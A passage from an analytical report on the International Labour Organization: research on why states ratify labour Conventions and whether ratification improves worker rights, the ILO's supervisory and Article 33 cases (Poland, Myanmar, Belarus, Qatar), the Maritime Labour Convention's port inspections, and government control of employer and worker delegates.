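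The argument is valid, but its assumption about B is weak. A government may gain more prestige from ratifying when its peers have ratified, or when its voters care about international law. Legal tradition and peers could then predict ratification even if ratifying imposed no burden and had no effect. The study is therefore good evidence about which governments ratify, but it only indirectly shows what happens afterwards.

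It also stops before a surge of ratifications in the late 1990s. From 1997 to 2001, 46 countries ratified the minimum age Convention, compared with 59 in the 20 years before. Chau and Kanbur suggest two possible causes: an ILO campaign that began in 1995, and a 1996 declaration in which trade ministers at the World Trade Organization committed to core labour standards.

### Trade competitors

The oldest argument for labour treaties is that countries will accept costly rules if their competitors do too. The ILO's first Convention, which limited industrial work to eight hours a day, shows how the same reasoning can prevent ratification.

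The Conference adopted the Convention by a large majority in 1919. Five countries ratified it within three years (India, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Romania and Bulgaria), and then ratification stalled. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's 2011 paper describes a debate in the British House of Commons in April 1925 that explains much of the problem. The Liberal Herbert Fisher wanted Britain to ratify only if Germany and one or two other industrial powers did, and said Italy, Austria and Belgium were also willing to ratify if other powers did. A Conservative, Guy Kindersley, complained that uneven ratification had widened the differences between countries, when the aim was for everyone to ratify together.

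The Convention faced obstacles besides competition. British employers opposed it, and so did a powerful railway union. Socialist parties governed Britain, Germany and the three Scandinavian countries at various times without ratifying it. Still, several governments were waiting for one another to ratify, and the ILO had no way to make them do so at the same time.

#### Testing the effect

Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2014), in *Why do states commit to international labor standards?*, tested whether this pattern holds more widely, using data on seven fundamental Conventions and 187 countries from 1948 to 2009. They compared two explanations. One is that governments follow their trade rivals because they fear losing business, and the other is that they follow countries they regard as social peers to be in good standing with them.

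Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi used spatial regression, which gives each country a score based on what other countries have done, with some countries counting more than others. To measure trade competition, they gave more weight to countries that export similar goods. If Bangladesh and Cambodia both export mostly clothing, a ratification by Cambodia raises Bangladesh's score more than a ratification by an oil exporter would.

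They found strong evidence for both explanations. In the draft they published three years earlier, the evidence for social peers was clearly stronger than the evidence for trade rivals. The relative importance of the two seems to depend on modelling choices, so the finding that both matter is more reliable than any ranking of them.

The web appendix to *Why do states commit to international labor standards?* gives estimates from a second measure of trade rivalry, based on exports in 17 sectors. A one-unit rise in the score for competitors' ratifications multiplied the yearly chance of ratification by about:

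- 3 for the older forced labour Convention (No. 29)
- 2.3 for discrimination (No. 111)
- 1.6 for freedom of association, collective bargaining, equal pay and the newer forced labour Convention (Nos. 87, 98, 100 and 105)
- 1 for the minimum age (No. 138), which means no effect

These figures are more useful for comparing Conventions than for judging the size of the effect, because one unit of the score does not correspond to one more competitor ratifying. The figure of zero for the minimum age Convention is surprising, since child labour is a standard example of how a country might undercut its rivals.

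In these estimates, ratifications by neighbouring countries had no clear effect on whether a country ratified Nos. 98 and 105, the two Conventions for which Chau and Kanbur had found regional peer effects. Perhaps neighbours mattered in the earlier study partly because they often export similar goods.

Governments may also consider their rivals' position on each treaty less carefully than the theory suggests. Most countries ratified more than one of the seven Conventions in the same year, and Botswana, Eritrea and the Gambia ratified all seven at once. A government that ratifies seven treaties in a year is probably making one political decision. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi allowed for this by pooling six of the Conventions, and found that competitors' ratification of one Convention also made a country more likely to ratify others.

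#### When peers tip the balance

Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi suspected that ratification by other countries matters most where a Convention's domestic supporters and opponents are evenly matched. They tested this on the equal pay Convention (No. 100), using the share of women in parliament as a rough measure of domestic support. Among democracies, ratification by social peers made a country more likely to ratify only where women held between 2.9% and 13.3% of the seats. In that group, a one-unit rise in the peer score increased the yearly chance of ratification by about 80%.

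The idea is plausible, but the test is weak. The result in the middle group was significant only at the 10% level. The other two groups had 15 and 9 ratifications, too few to rule out a similar effect.

A few states ratified conventions when almost none of their rivals or peers had. Britain, Norway and Sweden, for example, ratified the freedom of association Convention in 1949. Most of these early ratifiers were democracies with above-average incomes.

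These results seem to contradict Boockmann, who found no sign of external pressure. The samples explain at least some of the difference. Boockmann studied Conventions from 1975 to 1995, which were mostly technical and attracted little attention abroad. The other two studies covered fundamental Conventions, which governments, unions and trade negotiators watch much more closely. Other countries' choices probably influence a government mainly when people outside the labour ministry have heard of the treaty.

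### Does ratification change conduct?

Economists have often used the number of Conventions a country has ratified as a stand-in for its labour standards, with inconsistent results. Chau and Kanbur mention one study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that found no relationship between ratification and exports, and another by the economist Jai Mah that found a negative one. Such studies provide little evidence about the ILO if ratification is a poor guide to what happens in workplaces.

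The main difficulty is selection bias. Countries choose whether to ratify, and their reasons may also affect how they treat workers. Suppose ten countries score 8 out of 10 on workers' rights and ten others score 4. If only the first ten ratify a Convention, ratifiers will score four points higher than non-ratifiers even if the Convention has no effect.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each country with itself before and after ratification. This removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as legal tradition, but not the effect of other changes that happen at the same time as ratification. A new government that cares about workers may ratify a Convention and also strengthen its labour inspectorate, which would make ratification look more effective than it was. A government that is becoming more repressive may ratify to deflect criticism, and ratification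 would then appear to have made conditions worse.

It is just as hard to prove that ratification changes nothing. A careful government changes its law before it ratifies, so that it complies from the start, and a before-and-after comparison then counts the improvement as happening before ratification. Countries that do not ratify may also copy the standard, which shrinks the measured gap between them and the ratifiers even though the Convention has worked. If every country ratifies, as with Convention No. 182, there are no non-ratifiers left to compare.

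#### Unemployment benefits and maternity leave

Studies of a single area of labour policy have the advantage of measuring the outcome that the treaty covers. *The ratification of ILO conventions and the provision of unemployment benefits* (Kim 2010) examines government spending on those benefits. Ratification was associated with higher spending only in countries that had ratified more than two of the relevant Conventions.

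Commitments may add up, with a single ratification too weak to affect a budget. But Kim also found that democracy, region, income and globalisation were the main influences on ratification, and all four could affect welfare spending directly. Countries that ratify three or more Conventions on unemployment benefits may have been building large welfare states anyway.

Son (2023), in *¿Son efectivos los tratados internacionales solo para los Estados ratificantes?* (Are international treaties effective only for ratifying states?), studied maternity leave in 160 countries from 1883 to 2018. Soon after the Conference adopted Conventions on maternity leave, both the countries that ratified them and the countries that did not improved their leave. Son argues that governments which did not ratify followed the standards to gain legitimacy.

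If Son is right, an ILO standard can work without ratification, and every study that compares ratifiers with non-ratifiers underestimates its effect. Alternatively, something else may have driven both the Conventions and the national laws. More women took paid jobs during the 20th century, and women's movements campaigned in many countries at once. The Conference may have adopted its maternity Conventions because opinion was already shifting. The timing supports Son's account but does not rule out this alternative.

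#### Core ratifications and worse worker rights

The most pessimistic finding, by the political scientists Dursun Peksen and Robert Blanton, is that countries that had ratified more fundamental Conventions had worse worker rights. They call this "radical decoupling", in which governments ratify to improve their reputation and access to trade, then neglect the standards at home. They conclude that not ratifying may be better than ratifying without applying the standards.

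Samwer summarises their work in *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards* and reaches a similar result with data on 132 countries from 1981 to 2011. The main outcome was a worker rights score from 0 (no respect) to 2 (full respect), which researchers had coded from US State Department reports. Samwer compared changes within countries and controlled for factors including income, democracy, trade and foreign investment.

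Each additional fundamental Convention ratified was associated with a score 0.026 points lower before 1998 and 0.036 points lower after 1998. By the later estimate, ratifying all seven Conventions in the data would be associated with a drop of about a quarter of a point on the two-point scale. The decline is modest, but a treaty meant to protect workers should not be associated with any decline.

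Samwer expected better results in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because unions and campaigners there have a reason to use a treaty and some freedom to do so. The estimated effect on worker rights was positive but not statistically significant, and the estimated effect on labour practices was still negative. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that Conventions can have positive effects in these countries, which is more than the results support.

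There are three main reasons to doubt that ratification itself made things worse:

1. **Selection.** Peksen and Blanton found no significant link between earlier working conditions and ratification, which is some reassurance. They also used a country's "ratification hurdles", the obstacles its system puts in the way of any treaty, to isolate ratification that had nothing to do with labour policy. But a political system that makes treaties hard to ratify may affect workers' rights in other ways too. Samwer proposes using development aid for the same purpose. This has a similar weakness, since donors may fund labour programmes or attach conditions about workers' rights.
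2. **Reporting.** Samwer's measure of labour practices draws partly on reports by the Committee of Experts. A country that ratifies gets more scrutiny from the Committee, so more of its violations may end up in the data even if nothing has changed in its factories. The main score avoids this problem because it relies only on the State Department.
3. **Changing yardsticks.** The State Department's standards have also changed over the years, so a lower score does not necessarily mean worse conditions. Samwer adds controls for this, but they may not remove all of it.

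Ratifying the fundamental Conventions has not brought a general improvement detectable with these measures. The evidence that it causes harm is much weaker.

### The 1998 Declaration

In 1998 the Conference adopted the Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work, which commits every member, by virtue of membership and without ratification, to four principles: freedom of association and collective bargaining, and an end to forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. In 2022 the Conference added a fifth, a safe and healthy working environment.

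The Declaration did not make the fundamental Conventions binding on states that had not ratified them, but a state must report to the ILO each year on the principles of any it has not ratified. Employers and workers cannot use the Declaration to bring a representation or complaint under Articles 24 to 26, which apply only to ratified Conventions.

Critics have attacked the Declaration from opposite sides. As Samwer recounts, the human rights lawyer Philip Alston objected in 2004 that it referred to principles instead of rights, relied on voluntary compliance and replaced enforcement with promotion. On his view, states could claim to support core labour standards without accepting the detailed duties in the Conventions.

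American employers worried that the Declaration would demand too much. USCIB, the business council that represents them at the ILO, describes it as a political statement, legally distinct from the Conventions, and complains that the ILO blurs this distinction by measuring progress on the principles against what the Conventions require. Both objections have some force. The principles are too general to assess without a more detailed standard, and the Conventions are the obvious choice, but many states have refused to be bound by them.

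Defenders value its simplicity, because a government or trade negotiator can work with four or five principles much more easily than with almost 200 Conventions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States, for example, has written key ILO principles into trade agreements as enforceable provisions but has never included an ILO Convention in one. Members of Congress feared that including the Conventions could expose conflicting American laws to challenge. The principles were general enough to avoid some of that resistance.

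Samwer tested whether the ILO's change of approach in 1998 improved results and found that it did not. However, the test covered only whether ratified Conventions were associated with better worker rights after 1998 than before, while the 1998 Declaration's main innovation was to reach states that had not ratified. The Declaration also applied to every member at once, so there are no unaffected countries to compare them with, and Samwer acknowledges that financial crises may have affected the later period.

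Another fear was that governments would treat the Declaration as a substitute for ratification. There is no sign of this in the totals. About 105 countries had ratified the minimum age Convention by 2001, and 176 have now. The Declaration may have contributed to the increase, but it cannot explain all of it, because ratifications had begun to surge before 1998.

The principle of safe and healthy work, added to the Declaration in 2022, covers many more states than the Conventions behind it. By November 2023, 80 members had ratified the main occupational safety Convention, No. 155, and 62 had ratified its companion, No. 187. The 107 members that had not ratified No. 155 were still committed to the principle through the Declaration, but no union could bring a representation against them for breaking that Convention.

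## Supervision and sanctions: the case record

The ILO supervises compliance with its Conventions through written reports, public questioning and, in the worst cases, appeals to other states to act. It cannot fine a government that breaks a Convention, and it has no inspectors of its own. It has used Article 33, its strongest measure, three times.

### Reports and comments

A state that ratifies a Convention must send the ILO a detailed first report and then shorter ones, every three years for the fundamental Conventions and every six for most others. It must also send copies to its national employers' and workers' organisations, which can add comments or write to the ILO directly. The Committee of Experts meets for about two weeks at the end of each year to review the reports and comments. Each member takes the lead on a group of Conventions. The Committee agrees its comments by consensus,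 but its opinions are not binding.

Many governments report late or not at all. For the session of December 2025, the ILO asked for 1,913 reports and received 1,417, or 74%, according to the Arabic edition of the Committee of Experts' general report, *تقرير لجنة الخبراء بشأن تطبيق الاتفاقيات والتوصيات* (2026). Only 55% arrived by the September deadline, up from 42% a year earlier. The Committee named 37 countries that had not replied to most or all of its earlier comments, including Canada and the United States. Syria, however, sent more than 40 overdue reports, clearing a backlog of about ten years.

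A government can delay the process by staying silent, but not indefinitely. If a union sends comments and the government does not answer, the Committee usually waits. It proceeds without a reply if the allegations involve life and death, fundamental rights or irreparable harm. If a first report is three years overdue, the Committee can examine the country using public information. In December 2025 it warned seven states that it might do so.

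The Committee makes two kinds of comment. "Observations" deal with serious or long-standing failures and appear in its published report. "Direct requests" go to the government and mostly raise technical points or ask for information, but they are also public online. The Committee made 613 observations and 1,025 direct requests at this session. In another 228 cases it had nothing to add.

Employer members of the Committee on Standards see the number of comments as evidence of widespread non-compliance, and blame governments that ratify without checking whether they can comply. They want to abolish direct requests and have the Office ask for clarifications instead. The worker members defend direct requests as a legitimate part of the dialogue with governments. The employers may be right about careless ratification, but the number of comments is a poor measure of it, because a request for information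 is not a finding of breach.

Unions provide most of the Committee's outside information, having submitted 744 of the 898 comments from employers' and workers' organisations. Without the unions, the Committee would depend much more on what governments chose to disclose.

#### Cases of progress

When a government fixes a specific problem after the Committee has commented on it, the Committee notes this "with satisfaction". It notes less complete steps, such as a draft law, "with interest". In the 2026 report it expressed satisfaction in 25 cases, across 24 countries, and interest in 199. It has recorded 3,288 cases of satisfaction since 1964.

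That is an average of about 52 a year, so the latest figure is less than half the average. Governments have not necessarily become less responsive, since the ILO now asks for reports on each Convention less often than it used to. The Committee also warns that its satisfaction on one point does not mean a country complies with the rest of the Convention. And the Committee does not try to establish whether the government would have changed the law anyway.

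These figures will soon be harder to compare over time. Under a reform described in the ILO's *The Future of Reporting* (2026), most governments had no regular reports due in 2026. From 2027 they will file one report for each of 15 themes, such as forced labour or wages, covering every Convention they have ratified on that theme. Other governments will be able to read each report once the Committee of Experts has examined it, but the reporting government can mark parts of it as restricted.

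### Public questioning

The Employers' and Workers' groups negotiate the Committee on Standards' list of cases between them, so these two non-government groups largely decide which governments must answer questions in public each June. The Committee of Experts can press for a case to be listed by asking a government to give full details to the Conference. In 2026 it did this for Eritrea on forced labour, Mali on the worst forms of child labour, and Russia on freedom of association.

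A government representative answers the case, and then employers, workers and other governments speak. The committee then adopts conclusions, in which it may call for a change in the law or invite the government to accept an ILO mission. It took 24 cases in 2025, according to BWI (2025), a global federation of construction unions, and 23 in 2026, equal to about 4% of that year's observations. The Turkish Ministry of Labour and Social Security notes that the committee also held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar in 2026.

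The committee normally adopts its conclusions by consensus, but some governments have begun to resist. In *ILC114* (2026), a statement to the committee's closing session, the European Union complained that two governments had insisted on a vote on the conclusions about them, one for the third time. Another government had not made itself available when its case was due. Such tactics suggest that governments dislike being on the list, but don't show that being listed changes what they do at home.

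### Representations, complaints and freedom of association cases

Three further procedures start with an accusation instead of a routine report. The figures below on these procedures come from *Comparing the ILO Mechanisms*, an undated guide by the human rights federation FIDH, except for the number of commissions of inquiry. That number runs to March 2025 and comes from *国际劳工组织监督制度*, a factsheet on the complaints procedure by the International Organisation of Employers.

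| Procedure | Who can start it | Must the state have ratified the Convention? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation (Article 24) | Any employers' or workers' organisation | Yes | 252 representations |
| Complaint (Article 26) | A state that has ratified the same Convention, a Conference delegate, or the Governing Body | Yes | About 35 complaints and 15 commissions of inquiry |
| Committee on Freedom of Association | Employers' or workers' organisations, or governments | No | More than 3,300 cases |

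The Governing Body usually gives a representation to a committee of three of its members, one from each group. They examine the documents and recommend what the government should do. The Governing Body can publish the representation if it finds the government's answer unsatisfactory. FIDH warns in *Representations Regarding Violations of ILO Conventions* that a case can run for years without an interim result that campaigners could use, but adds that people see the procedure as less political than a request for a commission of inquiry.

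The Committee on Freedom of Association has an independent chair and members from all three groups. It has handled far more cases than the other two procedures combined, partly because it can examine states that have not ratified Conventions Nos. 87 and 98. The ILO reasons that a state accepts the principle of freedom of association when it joins. A union in the United States, China or India can therefore bring a case about union rights, but the committee can only recommend changes.

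#### From a complaint to a commission of inquiry

A commission of inquiry normally consists of three independent people who take evidence and try to visit the country. The Governing Body often delays appointing one and uses the threat of an inquiry to bargain with the government.

The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) describes how the Governing Body handled several complaints. One against Bangladesh has been open since 2019. In spring 2026 the Governing Body noted some progress on Bangladesh's labour law and postponed a decision until at least March 2027. It closed a complaint against Chile without appointing a commission and sent the allegations about union rights to the Committee on Freedom of Association. A complaint against Saudi Arabia cited five Conventions, but the Governing Body accepted it for only three because Saudi Arabia had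 not ratified the other two.

An investigation can be slow to start even after the Governing Body chooses one. The Governing Body named the three members of a commission on Nicaragua in June 2025. It settled their pay, at $350 a day, and how to finance the estimated cost of $810,244 only at its session of March and April 2026, and then told them to start without delay.

### Article 33

The ILO's 1919 constitution gave it stronger formal powers than it has today. A commission of inquiry could recommend economic measures against a state, and other members could then apply them. The ILO never used this power, and a 1946 amendment removed it. Article 33 now allows the Governing Body to recommend whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to make a state carry out a commission's recommendations. The Conference then votes on the proposed action.

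By June 2026 the Conference had used Article 33 against two states:

| State | Commission of inquiry reported | Conference acted | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 1998 | 2000 | Lifted in 2012 and 2013 |
| Belarus | 2004 | 2023 | In force |
| Myanmar | 2023 | 2025 | In force |

Press reports sometimes get this count wrong. Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025) calls the 2025 resolution the second use, omitting Belarus. ITUC's *Myanmar* (2025), a statement from the main international union confederation, correctly calls it the third.

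The Conference acted about two years after the commission's report in both Myanmar cases and 19 years after it in the Belarus case. The Constitution sets no timetable, so the delay depends on how long the Governing Body is willing to keep negotiating. The Conference has never taken such action on Venezuela, although a commission reported on it in 2019 and the Governing Body still deplored the lack of progress in November 2025.

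### Four cases

#### Poland

Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, jailed leaders of the independent union Solidarity and dissolved the union the following year. Poland had ratified Conventions Nos. 87 and 98 in 1957. In June 1982 worker delegates from France and Norway filed a complaint, and a commission of inquiry concluded in 1984 that Poland had violated both Conventions. The government refused to cooperate with the commission and gave notice that it would leave the ILO, but never left.

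In April 1989 the government legalised Solidarity again. Lech Wałęsa, the union's leader, later said the commission had contributed significantly to Polish democracy. He was well placed to know how much the finding had encouraged Solidarity's members, but less so to know what had moved the government. By 1989 Poland also had heavy foreign debt and a new wave of strikes, and the Soviet leader was unlikely to send troops. The United States had imposed trade sanctions in 1982 and lifted them in 1987. The commission may have helped, but Solidarity could well have regained its legal status without it.

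#### Myanmar

The first Myanmar case is better evidence that the ILO can have an effect. In 1996, 25 worker delegates complained that the military government was forcing civilians to carry army supplies and build roads. A commission of inquiry found in 1998 that forced labour was widespread and systematic. In June 2000 the Conference used Article 33 to ask governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure they were not supporting forced labour.

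The resolution did not oblige anyone to impose sanctions, but it gave those who wanted them an official finding to cite. The US Congress referred to it in the 2003 law that banned imports from Myanmar. The European Union had already withdrawn Myanmar's tariff preferences over forced labour in 1997, before the commission reported.

Myanmar's government let an ILO liaison officer into the country in 2002. In 2007 it agreed to a system through which victims could complain of forced labour without being punished. A new law banned the practice in 2012, and the Conference lifted its restrictions in two steps in 2012 and 2013, allowing Myanmar to take part fully in the ILO again. The EU restored the tariff preferences soon afterwards. The military had meanwhile begun a wider political opening, so the ILO was only partly responsible for these changes. But the complaints system was the ILO's own work,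 and the EU relied on the ILO's judgement in restoring the preferences.

Myanmar's army seized power again in February 2021. A second commission of inquiry reported in 2023 on forced labour and attacks on unions, and in June 2025 the Conference adopted a new Article 33 resolution by consensus. Eleven Myanmar reported that the labour ministry called the resolution politically motivated and said it would not affect any business.

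In spring 2026 the Governing Body acknowledged that the authorities had released some detained unionists, but found no credible progress towards carrying out the commission's recommendations. The resolution had left much to other states, and in June 2026 IndustriALL (2026), a global union federation, was still asking governments for sanctions and an end to preferential trade agreements.

#### Belarus

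Belarus ratified Conventions Nos. 87 and 98 in 1956. Worker delegates filed a complaint in 2003, and in 2004 a commission of inquiry recommended that the government stop interfering in independent unions. The EU withdrew the country's tariff preferences in 2007 because Belarus had not complied. In 2022 the authorities arrested the leaders of the independent unions, including Aliaksandr Yarashuk, a member of the ILO's Governing Body, and dissolved the unions.

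The Conference invoked Article 33 against Belarus in June 2023. The vote was 301 to 54, with 108 abstentions, according to Salidarnast's *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023), published by a Belarusian union campaign site. Much like the resolution on Myanmar, it called on members to review their relations with the Belarusian government and press it to comply.

Yarashuk was free by November 2025, but the government had not returned his passport or resumed his pension payments. The ILO's Special Envoy told the Conference in June 2026 that the situation had worsened. Salidarnast's *Prisons, the FPB and the sham ‘social dialogue’ were once again discussed* reports the envoy's figures of more than 50 union activists still facing prosecution and at least 19 in detention. Salidarnast adds that no independent union remains in the country outside the state-backed federation. Salidarnast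 is a partisan source, but the Governing Body also found no progress.

Belarus still sends a delegation to the Conference. At the June 2026 sitting, its deputy labour minister called the Article 33 decision the most unjust in the ILO's history. Russia, China and Iran were among the states that supported Belarus. Their support makes it easier for Belarus to find other partners when Western governments stop cooperating with it.

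#### Qatar

Qatar employed very large numbers of migrant workers, many of them building for the 2022 World Cup. Its sponsorship system required workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Two international union federations made a representation about forced labour in 2013, and in June 2014 worker delegates filed a complaint under the Conventions on forced labour (No. 29) and labour inspection (No. 81). The complaint could not cover the right to form a union because Qatar had ratified neither Convention No. 87 nor Convention No. 98.

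The Governing Body never appointed a commission of inquiry. It asked Qatar for reports and repeatedly postponed its decision, so the threat of an inquiry remained as the World Cup approached. According to Jakovleski and colleagues, the complaint ended after three years, when Qatar agreed to a three-year technical cooperation programme with the ILO. Qatar funded the programme itself, at a cost of about $25 million.

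Qatar removed the exit permit for most workers in 2018. In 2020 it allowed them to change jobs without their employer's consent and passed a minimum wage that applied to all nationalities. Human rights groups continued to report unpaid wages and employers who punished workers for trying to leave, and migrants still could not form unions. Even so, these legal changes were larger than any that either Article 33 resolution now in force has produced. The World Cup gave Qatar a strong reason to avoid a damaging inquiry, and the ILO could offer an alternative that critics would take seriously. But Qatar, the accused state, paid for the programme that replaced the investigation, and no commission published findings on what had happened to its workers.

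### The Maritime Labour Convention

In shipping, the ILO can put pressure on employers without waiting for their government to give in. The Maritime Labour Convention, 2006, covers seafarers' contracts, pay, hours, accommodation, food and medical care. It replaced dozens of older standards, and the Conference adopted it with no votes against.

#### Certificates and port inspections

The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, must inspect working conditions on board. A ship of 500 gross tonnage or more that sails internationally must carry a maritime labour certificate, valid for up to five years, and a declaration of how the shipowner meets the rules. When the ship enters a foreign port, inspectors there can check these papers. They normally accept a valid certificate as evidence of compliance, but they can inspect further if a seafarer complains or they see clear grounds for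 doubt. If conditions are plainly dangerous, or the breach is serious or repeated, they can detain the ship until the owner fixes the problem or agrees a plan to do so.

The Convention also forbids ports in ratifying states from treating ships from non-ratifying states better than those from ratifying states. A flag state therefore can't protect its shipowners from inspection by refusing to ratify, because its ships would face the same checks without a certificate to speed them up. This is a market-access condition, a rule that makes entry to a port, market or supply chain depend on meeting a standard.

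More than 100 states have ratified the Maritime Labour Convention, and ships registered in those states make up over 90% of the world's merchant tonnage. The states include Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the largest registries and long had a reputation for light regulation. China and India, which have refused to ratify the main Conventions on union rights, both ratified this one in 2015. The United States has not ratified it, but its ships are subject to inspection when they call at ports in countries that have.

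Port inspectors use their power to detain ships. In the first year after the Maritime Labour Convention took effect in August 2013, members of the Paris Memorandum, a network of European and Canadian port authorities, detained 113 ships for labour deficiencies, roughly one in six of all the ships they detained. The number doesn't measure how many ships comply, since it also depends on how often and how strictly inspectors check them. But each day of detention costs the shipowner money.

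The Marshall Islands is one of the 37 countries that failed to answer most or all of the Committee of Experts' comments. In most areas of labour law, the ILO could do little except ask again. But a port inspector in Rotterdam can still board a ship flying the Marshall Islands flag, whether or not its government has replied to the Committee.

#### Faster amendments

The Convention's detailed rules are also easier to change than those of an ordinary Convention. A Special Tripartite Committee of governments, shipowners and seafarers proposes amendments by a two-thirds majority, which must include at least half the voting power of each group. The Conference must then approve them, also by two-thirds. States that have already ratified the Convention usually have two years to object. An amendment fails if more than 40% of them object and the objectors represent at least 40% of the ratifying states'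 tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends for every ratifying state that did not object.

In June 2014, the Conference approved the first amendments, which dealt with abandoned seafarers and compensation for injury or death. They took effect in January 2017. Countries would have had to ratify an ordinary revision one by one. In return for the speed, each group received a stronger veto. Shipowners who vote together can block an amendment in the committee, whereas a united Employers' group needs government allies to defeat a Convention in the plenary. The committee also meets infrequently. It met in April 2025 and will not meet again until April 2028.

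#### Does market access explain its reach?

Market access is probably a large part of the explanation, but a similar clause in another ILO treaty has not been enough by itself. The 2007 fishing Convention (No. 188) also forbids better treatment for vessels from non-ratifying states, yet by 2025 fewer than 30 countries had ratified it. The threat of exclusion works best when an industry cannot avoid the places that enforce it, and many fishing boats land their catch at home and rarely enter a foreign port. The fishing Convention also permits port states to act against foreign vessels but, unlike the maritime one, does not require them to have an effective inspection system.

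Merchant shipping had other advantages. Shipowners' and seafarers' organisations had agreed in 2001 that they wanted a single global code, and many owners welcomed protection from competitors who treated crews badly. Ports already inspected ships for safety and pollution, so they could add labour checks to those inspections. The Convention's wide ratification shows what a market-access condition can do with industry support and working inspectors, but not that the same clause would overcome an industry determined to resist.

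Trade agreements tie market access to labour standards more loosely. Jakovleski and colleagues found labour provisions in 81 (29%) of the 279 agreements from 1993 to 2017 that they examined. Governments have rarely used sanctions to enforce these provisions, and often prefer to reward partners that accept labour standards. A government has to weigh a trade sanction against its other interests with that country, which makes its decision much more complicated than that of a port inspector who finds a dangerous ship.

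### Has supervision worked?

Belarus is the best evidence for the view that the ILO cannot make governments comply. More than two decades of findings, missions and resolutions did not save the country's independent unions, and its government still takes part in the International Labour Conference. Myanmar's present rulers have conceded little more than Belarus has. ILO criticism matters little to a government that regards free unions as a threat to its survival.

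The opposite view is that publicity works when someone outside the ILO attaches consequences to it. Poland wanted Western credit and trade, Myanmar's earlier rulers wanted an end to sanctions, and Qatar wanted a successful World Cup. All three eventually made concessions. This view fits the cases better than the idea that ILO supervision is useless, although Belarus did not give way even after losing its EU tariff preferences. Outside pressure has to be large compared with what the government would lose by complying.

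The same pattern would appear if outside pressure alone had produced the results. The best evidence that the ILO contributed comes from cases where outsiders relied on its findings, as the US Congress and the EU did with Myanmar, or where it designed the settlement, as in Qatar. In Poland, the ILO's influence is almost impossible to separate from outside pressure.

Whether a case counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. Poland looked like a failure in 1985 and a success in 1989, while Myanmar looked like a success in 2013 and had become a failure by 2022. With only four cases and at least as many possible explanations (sanctions, allies, domestic opposition, the wish for foreign investment), one can find some support for almost any theory.

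The famous disputes also over-represent stubborn governments, while the Committee of Experts' list of progress includes only successes. Researchers would get better evidence than all four cases together provide if they took a random sample of the 613 observations made in December 2025, followed it for ten years, and compared it with similar gaps in the law that the Committee had not commented on.

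## Capture: who fills the non-government seats and who pays

Employers' and workers' votes do little to check governments if governments or donors control the delegates who cast them. Capture can occur when a government picks compliant delegates, when organisations speak for people who never joined them, or when the ILO cannot do without a donor's money. Hard bargaining by a group for its own members, such as the Employers' group's challenge to the Committee of Experts over the right to strike, is not capture.

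### Governments that control the other two seats

A government that controls its country's employer and worker delegates has four votes at the Conference instead of two. Voting records are the best evidence of such control, because the Conference publishes final votes by name. If a country's employer and worker delegates never vote differently from its government over several decades, they probably aren't free to do so.

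Government control of delegates is easier to detect in employers' votes than in workers' votes. Worker delegates from free countries also support nearly every Convention, so controlled worker delegates are hard to tell apart by their votes. But employers outside the Eastern bloc regularly voted against Conventions, while the bloc's employers never did between 1960 and 1989.

The main safeguard is the rule that governments choose non-government delegates in agreement with the "most representative" organisations. The ILO Constitution qualifies this rule with the phrase "if such organizations exist", which has mattered a great deal.

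Anyone who thinks a government has broken the rule can file an objection with the Credentials Committee, which has one government, one employer and one worker member. The committee can recommend excluding a delegate, but only the Conference can exclude one, by two-thirds of the votes cast. Employers and workers together hold half the votes, so even if they all agreed, they would need the support of many governments. Governments have reason to hesitate, since they all nominate delegates too.

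The committee also hears complaints that a government did not pay a delegate's travel costs or stopped an accredited delegate from attending. A government can weaken an independent delegate this way without replacing anyone.

#### The Dutch worker delegate

The leading interpretation of the rule comes from a dispute among free unions. The Netherlands Confederation of Trades Unions, the country's largest union federation, had supplied the Dutch worker delegate to the first two Conferences. In 1921 three smaller federations agreed on a different candidate, whom the minister of labour nominated over the Confederation's protest.

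The Conference seated the delegate but asked for a legal opinion. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, received the request through the League of Nations and answered it on 31 July 1922 in its first advisory opinion. According to the United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012), the Court reasoned that the treaty referred to "organisations" in the plural and that the three federations together had more members than the Confederation. It considered agreement with all the main organisations an ideal that governments could rarely reach. A government had to do its best to get the agreement that would best represent the country's workers, and was itself to judge which organisations were the most representative.

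Albert Thomas, the first head of the International Labour Office, read the opinion as meaning that governments had a legal obligation to one another to consult more than one organisation where several were representative.

The Court's answer was sensible for the Netherlands because it stopped the largest federation from claiming the seat as of right. But it left the choice with the government, which the rule is supposed to restrain. A less scrupulous minister could assemble enough friendly unions to outnumber a critical one.

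#### Fascist Italy and the Soviet Union

Italy's Fascist government brought the unions under its control in the 1920s. From 1923 the Workers' group objected to the Italian worker delegate at every Conference and lost every time. According to Windmuller's *Soviet Employers in the ILO*, the employer and government delegates who outvoted it argued that Italy had no other workers' organisation to consult. On this reading, a government that had destroyed its independent unions could satisfy the rule more easily than one that tolerated several.

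The employers had the same problem in 1936, when the Soviet Union sent its first employer delegate, Alfred Kaulin, who ran a department of the ministry for water transport. The shipowners at that Conference complained that nominating officials as employers would give some governments "an undue preponderance of votes".

The Office sided with the Soviet Union. It reasoned that an employer is whoever employs people, that a state can be an employer just as a private owner can, and that the "state" is distinct from the "government". Windmuller finds the Office's note unusually one-sided for a secretariat and suspects that the Office feared losing the Soviet Union as a member.

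Léon Jouhaux, the leading French worker delegate, enjoyed the employers' discomfort. The employers had voted year after year to seat Fascist worker delegates and were now using the arguments he had used against them. They knew that a formal challenge would probably fail to win a two-thirds vote and would set a bad precedent, so they tried to have the question referred to the Permanent Court. In January 1938 a committee of the Governing Body voted 8 to 7 against asking the Court for a ruling. All five employers and two of the five workers voted in favour, and the other three workers and all five governments voted against.

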